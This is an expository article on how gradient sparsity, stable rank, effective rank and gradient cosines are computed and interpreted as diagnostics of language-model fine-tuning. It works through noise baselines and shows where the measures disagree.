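# Gradient sparsity, stable rank and related statistics as diagnostics of fine-tuning

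## What is measured when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing neural network to a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. It may change any of the billions of weights in a large language model. Researchers use a few summary statistics to describe whether that change is spread evenly across the network or concentrated in a few places. The normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio describes how evenly the change is spread over individual weights, stable rank and effective rank describe how many independent directions it uses, and the cosine between two gradients describes how far two training examples push the weights in the same direction. These statistics take little computation and require no test questions, which makes them tempting as a diagnostic of what a model has learned.

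### Weights, gradients and steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Most of the model's weights are in matrices that turn one such vector into another. A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and gives the vector $Wx$ of $m$ numbers. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 of these matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about half a billion weights.

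Training reduces a loss, a single number that falls as the model does better on the training text. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. For a weight matrix, it is a matrix $G$ of the same shape, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases.

An optimiser turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent replaces $W$ with $W - \eta G$, where $\eta$ is the small learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which keeps running averages of each entry's gradient and its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient therefore moves about as far as a weight with a large one, so the step can be fairly even across weights even when the gradient is very uneven.

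### Directions and their strengths

One can split any matrix $M$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \cdots$$

Each piece links one input pattern, $v_i$, to one output pattern, $u_i$. When applied to a vector, the piece returns $u_i$ multiplied by the amount of $v_i$ in that vector and by the strength $\sigma_i$. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns, which is why people call them independent directions. The strengths are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which cannot exceed the smaller of $m$ and $n$.

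The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. That total is the matrix's energy, and each direction holds a share of it. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its energy is 100 + 100 = 200, so a single direction holds half of it, yet the rank is 101. The matrix is more or less low-rank if we weight directions by their energy, but not if we only count them. Altaf finds that real fine-tuning changes have this shape, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

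Concentration over directions is a different property from concentration over entries. The identity matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has only 1,000 non-zero entries out of a million, so its energy is extremely concentrated over entries. But its singular values all equal 1, so its energy is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. In a matrix of the same size filled with ones, the energy is spread evenly over the entries, but one direction holds all of it. Rotating the coordinates would also destroy the sparsity of most sparse matrices without changing their singular values.

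The weight changes in trained models can also be sparse without being low-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and related methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, to within a small tolerance that allows for the limited precision of the stored numbers. Yet in the four models for which the paper lists ranks, the rank of the change in each matrix averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible.

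### SFT, DPO, GRPO and LoRA

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in stages. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) fine-tuned an open 7-billion-parameter model in a typical sequence, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million question-answer pairs, then direct preference optimisation on 260,000 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes what each stage usually does: the supervised stage teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly shapes style, and reinforcement learning improves performance on problems whose answers a program can check.

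Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $l$ tokens, the loss is the average surprise of the model at each token of the answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. For one pair the gradient of the loss is

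$$-\beta\, w\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-\mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy, and the weight $w$ grows as the model ranks the pair more wrongly. Whatever the two answers contribute equally to the gradient cancels in the subtraction.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and gives answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ the advantage

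$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all the answers to a question earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on text generated by the current model, whereas SFT and DPO normally use a data set fixed beforehand.

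*DeepSeekMath* also writes the gradients of all these methods as a weighted average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the tokens of some text. Every weight is 1 in SFT, while the weights in DPO and GRPO depend on preferences or rewards and may be negative. The methods thus differ in their source of text and their token weights, but their gradients have the same shape, so the same statistics can be computed for all of them.

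Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts what may change during fine-tuning, and it works with any of these losses. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. If $B$ has $r$ columns, the change cannot have a rank above $r$, so a low rank measured in the change after a LoRA run reflects the choice of $r$. For a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the size they discuss for GPT-3, a rank of 2 means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 151 million.

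### The gradient matrix, the stack and the update

Studies compute these statistics on three different objects, sometimes under the same name. This causes much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

The gradient matrix is the $m \times n$ matrix $G$ for one weight matrix and one example or batch. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, computed it for the attention mechanism's query, key, value and output matrices in each layer. They compared examples with high and low scores on various quality metrics, and they interpret a gradient spread over more directions as a sign of "richer updates". The gradient matrix itself gives only the locally best way to lower the loss on that data from the model's current weights. It does not show how the optimiser will rescale it or whether the next batch will push the weights back. A batch gradient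 is also an average, so two examples that pull in opposite directions can nearly cancel out.

A stack keeps the examples apart. To build one, flatten the gradient of each example into a single long row and pile the rows up. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, did this for 5,000 training examples and the 2.2 million trainable weights of a LoRA run, which gives a table of 5,000 rows and 2.2 million columns. Rosser calls it a gradient matrix, the very term that Li and colleagues use for the gradient of a single projection, and the rank of the one has little to do with the rank of the other. Suppose two examples both have the gradient

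$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two examples have the same gradient, the 2×2 identity matrix, which has rank 2. If we flatten each gradient into the row (1, 0, 0, 1) and stack the two rows, the resulting matrix has rank 1. The claim that "the gradients are low-rank" is then true of the stacked matrix, even though each gradient has full rank.

A stack of flattened gradients shows how closely the examples' gradients agree, which the pairwise gradient cosine summarizes directly. Rosser used the average cosine to score groups of related examples; a group of short factual questions reached 0.725, where 1 would mean identical directions. Because flattening discards the arrangement into rows and columns, a stack's singular values do not describe how any layer transforms its input. The sample size also limits how many of them can be nonzero, because the rank cannot exceed the number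 of rows. The same limit applies when the rows are snapshots of the weights, as in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), which stacks the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run and takes the singular directions of the result. Any $t$ points fit in a space of $t-1$ dimensions, so a few dozen checkpoints of a model with hundreds of millions of weights will lie in a tiny subspace however training goes, and the more interesting question is whether that subspace is useful.

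The update, $\Delta W$, is the weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the one before. It is the only one of these objects that an outsider can compute from two released models, without the training data or code. Hu and colleagues describe it as the "accumulated gradient update", and Mukherjee and colleagues caption a figure of it "accumulated gradients". This description is exact under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, where $\Delta W = -\eta\,(G_1 + G_2 + \cdots + G_T)$. It is not exact under Adam, which rescales every entry at every step. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights regardless of the data.

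The total update to a model's weights is the sum of the changes made at each training step, so even when measured exactly it does not show the individual changes. In a reinforcement-learning run with a method called PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 20% of the weights changed consistently, 72% never changed, and 8% received gradients that cancelled out over the run. The last two groups look the same in the total update. The update also does not show which examples caused a change, or when.

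Measuring a fine-tuning update also requires the right starting checkpoint. When Altaf compared the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main release of its supposed base, the cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00. Seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the same study scored 0.99 or more, and even code and mathematics specialists, which had trained on far more data, scored between 0.20 and 0.60 against their bases. The difference between the two OLMo checkpoints is therefore not a fine-tuning update, even though one can still compute its rank.

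A finding about one measured quantity, such as the gradient at a single step, needs further argument before it applies to another, such as the change in weights over a whole run. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) proves that, if the training signal is bounded, a weight to which the model's output is insensitive must have a small expected gradient. The theorem covers only a single step. The paper uses experiments to study the whole run, which also depends on the optimiser.

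### What a low number is supposed to mean

The idea that fine-tuning is a small change predates most of these measurements. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) restricts the weights to a $d$-dimensional subspace around their original values, and defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ at which training still reaches a satisfactory solution. Inspired by that work, Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change in each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank", and reported that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning data sets, and in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

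These results show that a narrow change can be enough, but not whether training makes one when it isn't constrained to. The near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues measured suggest that it often doesn't, at least if every direction counts equally, however small the change along it.

People also interpret the same statistic differently. Engineers welcome a low rank because it means fine-tuning can use fewer resources. Li and colleagues associate gradients that have few directions with poor training data. In the debate over whether alignment training is superficial, meaning that it mostly teaches a model which style to answer in, a low-rank update looks like evidence of a shallow change. Altaf describes the common intuition that a full-rank update suggests a diffuse change.

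The algebra alone does not show that a low-rank update or a sparse gradient makes a small, targeted or shallow change to a model. After fine-tuning, a layer that computed $Wx$ computes $Wx + \Delta W x$, so the effect of the update $\Delta W$ depends on the hidden states $x$. An update with a single direction could alter every answer if every hidden state contains a good deal of that direction's input pattern, while an update spread over thousands of directions could do very little if the hidden states rarely contain any of their input patterns. When do low rank and gradient sparsity indicate such a change, and when do they only reflect the shape of the matrices, the optimiser or the number format?

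The evidence has a natural order. Researchers first need each statistic's value on matrices with no structure, to know what counts as low. Theory then shows how much concentration to expect whatever the task, and measurements show how much real gradients and updates have. To connect a statistic with what a model learned from the data, researchers have to vary the data and hold the rest of the training fixed. Prediction is a harder test, because they must use the statistic to identify something about a model that they did not already know. Intervention is harder still, and involves removing or rescaling the concentrated directions to see whether behaviour changes. The link from weights to hidden states comes last, and any claim about what a model has learned depends on it.

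## The statistics and their values on known matrices

Multiplying every entry of a gradient or update by the same positive constant changes none of these statistics, because they measure only how its size is divided among entries, directions or examples. They differ in which other changes leave them unchanged and in how much weight they give to the largest entries or directions, so two of them can order the same two matrices differently.

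### Evenness over entries

Flatten a gradient or an update into a vector $g$ of $d$ numbers. Write $\|g\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of its entries and $\|g\|_2$ for its Euclidean norm, the square root of its energy. The normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio is

$$\rho(g)=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The ratio $\|g\|_1/(\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2)$ equals 1 when all entries of the gradient $g$ have the same absolute size, and $1/\sqrt d$ when only one entry differs from zero. It is also the cosine of the angle between $g$ and its sign vector, which has +1 or −1 in place of each entry of $g$ according to its sign (a zero may take either). This follows because the dot product of the two vectors is $\|g\|_1$ and the sign vector has length $\sqrt d$.

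That angle matters to optimisers that use only signs. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SIGNSGD*, studied a method that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. They defined the density of a vector as

$$\phi(g)=\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{d\,\|g\|_2^2},$$

which is the square of the ratio and runs from $1/d$ to 1. Their convergence bound for signSGD contains the density of the gradient noise divided by the density of the gradient. The method should therefore do well, compared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), when the gradient is about as dense as the noise.

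They checked this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 160 epochs (passes through the data) on the CIFAR-10 image set. At the start of every epoch, they froze the weights and made one extra pass over the data to compute the exact average gradient and the standard deviation of each weight's gradient. Over three runs with each of three optimisers, both vectors were dense, and their densities stayed within the same order of magnitude throughout training. Both densities jumped at epochs 80 and 120, when the learning rate dropped. The data did not change at those epochs, so gradient density depends on the training schedule as well as the data. "Dense" is a loose term here, because the minimum density is $1/d$ and a density of 0.1 is thousands of times higher.

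*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) points out that the density can fall to its floor of $1/d$ even when the loss is a simple quadratic, so no general lower bound above this can hold away from the training path.

Gradient noise seems to be less evenly spread across weights in language models than in ResNet-20. In *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026) use a concentration coefficient that is the reciprocal of density, so it is 1 for perfectly even noise and $d$ for noise in a single weight. They estimated it from 10,000 mini-batch gradients at each of five frozen checkpoints. Under SGD, noise was more concentrated in two small language models than in ResNet-20 at all five checkpoints. In both language models, noise was also more concentrated under SGD than under signSGD at every checkpoint after initialisation. They measured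 the noise, not the average gradient, in one run for each combination of model and optimiser.

Some papers use a version that runs the other way. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* and later work call it the Hoyer measure:

$$\text{Hoyer}(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}=\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt d-1}\,\bigl(1-\rho(g)\bigr).$$

For any vector as long as a gradient, the Hoyer measure is almost exactly $1-\rho$. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes it as a normalised ratio between ℓ1 and ℓ2, which is accurate but can be confusing, since a high value means sparse under Hoyer and dense under $\rho$. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six intuitive requirements, and only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of wealth inequality, met all of them. Hoyer failed the requirement that joining a vector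 to a copy of itself should leave its sparsity unchanged. $\rho$ meets this requirement because the copy doubles $\|g\|_1$ and multiplies both $\|g\|_2$ and $\sqrt d$ by $\sqrt 2$. Values of $\rho$ can therefore be compared between matrices of different sizes, unlike raw ℓ1/ℓ2 values.

### Five measures of rank

Let $M$ be an $m\times n$ matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$, where $r=\min(m,n)$. The share of the energy in direction $i$ is $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$.

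- The threshold count is the number of singular values above some fraction of the largest, often 1%.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest $k$ for which $p_1+\dots+p_k\ge 0.9$.
- The entropy effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i)$, where $q_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$.
- The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$.
- The stable rank is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, which equals $1/p_1$.

Each statistic ranges from 1 to $r$. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, every statistic equals $k$ except the energy rank, which is $0.9k$ rounded up. Rotating the inputs or outputs of the matrix doesn't change any of them.

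They disagree whenever the singular values are unequal. A 100 by 100 version of the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, has an energy of 100 + 99 = 199.

The stable rank is 199/100, or about 2.0. The squared shares sum to $(100^2+99)/199^2$, and the participation ratio is the reciprocal, about 3.9. The 90% energy rank is 81, because the top direction supplies 100 of the required 179.1 units of energy and each further direction supplies 1. The singular values sum to 109, so the entropy is $\log 109-\tfrac{10}{109}\log 10$, and the entropy effective rank is its exponential, about 88. With a cutoff at 1% of the largest singular value, the threshold count is 100.

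So the same matrix has an effective dimension of 2, 4, 81, 88 or 100. None of these is a mistake.

The measures with a cutoff also depend on the cutoff chosen. In this example the threshold count is 100 for any cutoff up to a tenth of the largest singular value and 1 for any cutoff above that. The energy rank would be 1 if it were set at 50% instead of 90%. Real spectra have no such sharp drop, but the count still depends on the cutoff. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rank of gradients to predict whether a model can answer a question, and in one of its examples the count is 269 with a cutoff of $10^{-4}$ and 299 with $10^{-5}$.

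Software can set the cutoff by default, so users may not notice that a choice was made. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives Matlab's rule, which counts the singular values larger than the longer side of the matrix times the spacing of floating-point numbers near $\sigma_1$. For a matrix with 4,864 rows, the cutoff is about 0.0006 of the largest singular value in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-12}$ of it in 64-bit arithmetic. Two people could therefore run the same command on the same update and get different ranks because one of them first converted the weights to a different precision.

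Stable rank doesn't require a cutoff, and a tiny change to the matrix changes it only slightly. It can be far below the ordinary rank. In Ipsen and Saibaba's example, each singular value is half the previous one (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), and the stable rank stays below 4/3 however many singular values the matrix has.

But Ipsen and Saibaba show that stable rank lacks most of the properties of rank. Deleting a column can raise it. The 100 by 100 example can be written as a diagonal matrix with a 10 followed by 99 ones, and removing the column with the 10 raises the stable rank from 2.0 to 99. The stable rank of a sum can also exceed the sum of the stable ranks. If we add to the same diagonal matrix one whose only non-zero entry is −9, in the top left corner, the two matrices have stable ranks of 2.0 and 1, but their sum is the identity, which has stable rank 100. A sum of highly concentrated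 gradients therefore need not be concentrated. Multiplying by an invertible matrix can also push stable rank to its maximum or minimum, which will matter because some changes of basis leave a network's function unchanged.

The names of these statistics can also mislead. Ipsen and Saibaba note that other authors have called stable rank "effective rank" and "numerical rank", which are also the names of two other measures. They use "intrinsic dimension" for the sum of a positive semi-definite matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task. Wang and colleagues use "stable rank" for two formulas, one based on the singular values of a matrix of the form $AA^\top$ and the other on their squares. If $A$ had the spectrum of the worked example, $AA^\top$ would have one singular value of 100 and 99 equal to 1, so the first formula would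 give 2.0 and the second 1.01.

### Why the measures disagree

Three of the measures belong to one family, the exponentials of Rényi entropies, as Altaf explains. The member of order $\alpha$ is

$$R_\alpha=\Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Order 0 gives the ordinary rank, because every non-zero share raised to the power 0 is 1. The threshold count is a version of the ordinary rank with a cutoff. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum, which behaves like $p_1^\alpha$, so $R_\alpha$ approaches $1/p_1$, the stable rank.

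A higher power increases the ratio of large shares to small ones. In the worked example, the top direction has 100 times as much energy as any other. Raising the shares to the power 2 increases this ratio to 10,000, and raising them to the power 1/2 reduces it to 10.

| Order $\alpha$ | Top direction's part of the sum | $R_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 1/2 | 9% | 59.7 |
| 1 (as a limit) | 50% | 19.7 |
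| 2 | 99% | 3.9 |
| ∞ | 100% | 2.0 |

For any matrix, $R_\alpha$ never increases with the order $\alpha$, so it is not a notable finding that an update's stable rank is lower than its participation ratio.

The entropy effective rank is defined like the order 1 member of the family, except that it uses the entropy of the singular values instead of the entropy of their squares. In the example, it is 88, while the order 1 value is 19.7. The 90% energy rank is not in the family.

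The entry statistic fits the same scheme. If $p_i$ is the share of the energy in entry $i$ instead of direction $i$, then $R_{1/2}=\|g\|_1^2/\|g\|_2^2$, which is $d$ times the density. So density is the order-1/2 measure divided by its maximum, and the normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio is the square root of density. Conversely, *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes that sparsity measures such as Hoyer's become measures of low rank when applied to singular values.

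The ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio has a low order, so it responds weakly to a few very large entries. Suppose a vector has a million entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. The large entry holds half of the energy, so the order-∞ measure is 2 out of a possible million, but the ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio is still 0.71 out of a possible 1. When a study finds gradients "dense" by the ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio and "concentrated" by stable rank, the two measures differ both in what they apply to (entries or directions) and in their order (1/2 or ∞).

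### Entries and directions vary separately

Even setting the order aside, measuring a matrix by its entries can give a different result from measuring it by its directions, as the identity matrix and the matrix of ones showed. Both statistics have simple values on these and other standard $n$ by $n$ matrices.

| Matrix | ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One non-zero entry | $1/n$ | 1 |
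| All ones | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | $1/\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
| Hadamard (entries ±1, rows at right angles) | 1 | $n$ |
| Product $uv^\top$ of two Gaussian vectors | about 0.64 | 1 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | about 0.80 | about $n/4$ |

For the $n\times n$ identity, the absolute entries add up to $n$, the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt n$ and there are $n^2$ entries, so the ratio is $n/(\sqrt n\cdot n)=1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.03 for $n=1{,}000$. For a rank-one product with entries $u_iv_j$, each norm is the product of the corresponding norms of $u$ and $v$, so the ratio is $\rho(u)\,\rho(v)$. A Gaussian vector has a ratio of about 0.80, so the product of two Gaussian vectors has a ratio of about 0.64.

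The ratio and the stable rank can each change while the other stays fixed. Multiplying the identity by a Hadamard matrix divided by $\sqrt n$, which is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), raises the ratio from $1/\sqrt n$ to 1 and keeps every singular value at 1. Randomly shuffling the entries of the Gaussian product $uv^\top$ raises the stable rank from 1 to roughly $n/4$, but the ratio stays at 0.64 because it doesn't depend on where the entries are.

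The ratio thus depends on the choice of axes. For trained weights that choice isn't arbitrary, because optimisers such as Adam and signSGD update each weight separately. Balles and colleagues show that rotating the loss surface relative to the axes changes the curvature bound that governs sign-based descent, but not the corresponding bound for plain gradient descent.

Extreme sparsity forces a low rank, because a matrix with $k$ non-zero entries has rank at most $k$. But a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can have full rank with only a thousand of its million entries non-zero, and even very sparse fine-tuning updates change far more entries than that.

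### The values that noise gives

A ratio of 0.8 or a stable rank of 200 is hard to interpret without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. The usual reference matrix has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and equal variance.

For the ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio, take the variance to be 1, since scale doesn't matter. The average absolute value of an entry is

$$2\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80.$$

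When $d$ is large, $\|g\|_1$ is close to $0.80\,d$ and $\|g\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt d$, so the ratio is close to 0.80 and the density close to 0.64. A completely unstructured gradient is therefore noticeably below the maximum of 1.

The same argument works for other distributions, where the ratio approaches the mean absolute value divided by the root mean square. This is 0.87 for entries spread uniformly around zero and 0.71 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian. A measured value of 0.7 could therefore come from noise with a non-Gaussian distribution, even if the gradient is not concentrated in any part of the network.

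Unequal noise lowers the ratio much further. Suppose each weight has its own noise scale $s_i$, so that its gradient is $s_i$ times an independent standard Gaussian. Then the ratio is about $0.80\,\rho(s)$. If a tenth of the weights have ten times the noise scale of the rest, $\rho(s)$ is 0.58 and the ratio is 0.46, even though the gradient contains no signal. Layers commonly have gradients of different sizes, so a ratio computed over a whole network will usually be lower than the ratios of its separate matrices. Tao and colleagues found unequal noise scales in language models, so pure noise in those models would give a ratio below 0.80.

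Heavy tails are another reason for caution. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, argue that gradient noise in language modelling is better described by distributions that may have infinite variance. Their condition concerns how one weight's gradient varies from batch to batch. If the values across weights had similar tails, the root mean square would keep growing with the number of weights while the mean absolute value levelled off, so the ratio of the mean absolute value to the root mean square would drift towards zero as the model got larger. Shuffling the entries of a real gradient can't supply a baseline either, because it doesn't change the ratio.

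For stable rank, random matrix theory supplies the missing quantity. The energy of a Gaussian $m$ by $n$ matrix is about $mn$, and its largest singular value is close to $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$. The stable rank is therefore about

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

When $m=n$ this is $n/4$, so a square update whose stable rank is 25% of the maximum is as spread out as random noise. This fraction is higher for elongated matrices. In the small Qwen model that Altaf studied, the formula predicts 0.25 of the maximum for the 896 by 896 matrices, 0.49 for the 4,864 by 896 ones and 0.53 for the 128 by 896 ones. The differences between two random initialisations of the model matched all three values to within 0.01. Differences in raw stable rank between, say, the query and key matrices in that model would therefore reflect their shapes.

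The participation ratio of a large Gaussian matrix is about $mn/(m+n)$, which is half of full rank for a square matrix. This follows from the expected sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, which is about $mn(m+n)$. The other baselines follow from the known distribution of the singular values. Readers can compare the approximate values for a 100 by 100 matrix with the worked example.

| Measure | Gaussian noise | One 10 and 99 ones |
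|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 99 | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | 81 | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | 51 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 50 | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 25 | 2.0 |

Stable rank and the 90% energy rank order the two matrices differently. The example is twelve times as concentrated as Gaussian noise by stable rank, but considerably less concentrated by the 90% energy rank. Stable rank depends on the largest singular value, so the example's single strong direction makes it low. The 90% energy rank mostly reflects the tail, and it is higher for the example because the 99 weak directions are all equally strong, whereas the singular values of a Gaussian matrix range from near zero to the maximum.

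The reference matrix has to have a form that training could have produced. A LoRA update of rank 16 has a stable rank of at most 16 whatever the data, so the appropriate reference is the product of two random thin matrices, which has a stable rank between about 12.5 and 16. A full Gaussian matrix is the wrong reference because it would put the noise value at 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

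### Cosines between gradients

The cosine between two gradients $g$ and $h$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(g,h)=\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2}.$$

The cosine between two examples' gradients runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and it doesn't change if both gradients are rotated in the same way. Unlike the rank measures, it depends on sign. A small plain gradient step on one example lowers the loss on the other if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative.

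Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles. If we rotate the axes so that $h$ lies along the first one, the cosine between $h$ and a random direction is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal expectations, so each expected square is $1/d$, and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. For the 2.2 million LoRA weights in Rosser's experiment, that is about 0.0007.

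By this standard almost any measured cosine looks significant. But the standard assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise has a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the expected squared dot product of two independent draws is $\sum\lambda_i^2$ and the expected squared length of each is $\sum\lambda_i$. A typical cosine is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}}{\sum\lambda_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt P},$$

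where $P$ is the participation ratio of the noise. If the noise effectively occupies 400 dimensions out of 2.2 million, unrelated gradients will have cosines of around 0.05 in either direction. They average out to zero over many independent pairs, so an average cosine is better evidence of a shared direction than any single one.

The average also depends on what counts as one gradient. Suppose that single examples have unit gradients with an average cosine of $c$. The average gradient of a batch of $B$ examples has an expected squared length of $(1+(B-1)c)/B$, because the parts on which the examples disagree shrink as they average out. The dot product between two separate batches is still $c$ on average, so the cosine between batches is about

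$$\frac{Bc}{1+(B-1)c}.$$

With $c=0.01$ and batches of 100, this gives 0.50. The cosine for the same model and data can therefore be 0.01 or 0.50, depending only on the batch size, so a comparison of cosines between two training methods has to use the same batch size for both.

### From cosines to rank

The average cosine limits the stable rank of a stack of gradients. Take $N$ gradients, scale each to length 1 and pile them up as the rows of a matrix $S$. The squared length of their sum contains $N$ terms equal to 1, one for each gradient with itself, and $N(N-1)$ cosines between different gradients. If those cosines average $c$, the length of the sum is

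$$\Bigl\|\sum_i g_i\Bigr\|_2=\sqrt{N\bigl(1+(N-1)c\bigr)}.$$

For 100 gradients of unit length, the combined gradient has length 10 when they are at right angles, 33 when their average cosine $c$ is 0.1, and 100 when they are identical. Even an average cosine of 0.1 therefore makes the combined gradient more than three times as long as it would be if the gradients were at right angles.

The table of all the cosines is the matrix $SS^\top$. As Ipsen and Saibaba note, the stable rank of $S$ equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $SS^\top$ divided by the largest. The sum is $N$, because every diagonal entry is 1. The largest eigenvalue is at least the value obtained by giving every gradient equal weight, which is the squared length of the sum divided by $N$, or $1+(N-1)c$. Hence, for positive $c$,

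$$\text{stable rank}(S)\le\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

With 100 gradients and $c=0.1$, the limit is 100/10.9, or 9.2. Adding more gradients hardly raises the limit, since the right-hand side never exceeds $1/c$. A million gradients with an average cosine of 0.1 have a stable rank of at most 10, in a space of any dimension. A study that reports both a modest average cosine and a low stable rank of the stack therefore has less evidence than it may seem to have, because the two are partly the same finding.

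A stack of gradients can have a low stable rank even when most of its energy lies outside the top direction. If 100 unit gradients all have pairwise cosines of 0.1, the stable rank is 9.2, but the shared direction holds only 10.9% of the energy. The other 89% is spread evenly over 99 directions. The participation ratio of this stack is 50. For unit gradients, it equals exactly $N/(1+(N-1)\overline{c^2})$, where $\overline{c^2}$ is the average squared cosine between pairs of different gradients. Because the cosines are squared, the participation ratio is much less sensitive to weak agreement than the stable rank.

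The inequality doesn't work in reverse. Suppose 50 gradients point one way and 50 point exactly the opposite way. The sum is zero and the average cosine is −1/99, just below the value for unrelated gradients, but the stack has rank 1. An average cosine near zero can therefore mean either that examples are unrelated or that they conflict along a single direction. The squared cosines distinguish the two cases because they are near 0 in the first and equal to 1 in the second.

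Scaling the gradients to length 1 also matters. Suppose 100 gradients are at right angles to one another, and 99 have length 1 while the other has length 10. Every cosine between them is zero, but the unscaled stack has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, so its stable rank is 2.0. The stable rank is low because one example has a large gradient, not because the examples agree.

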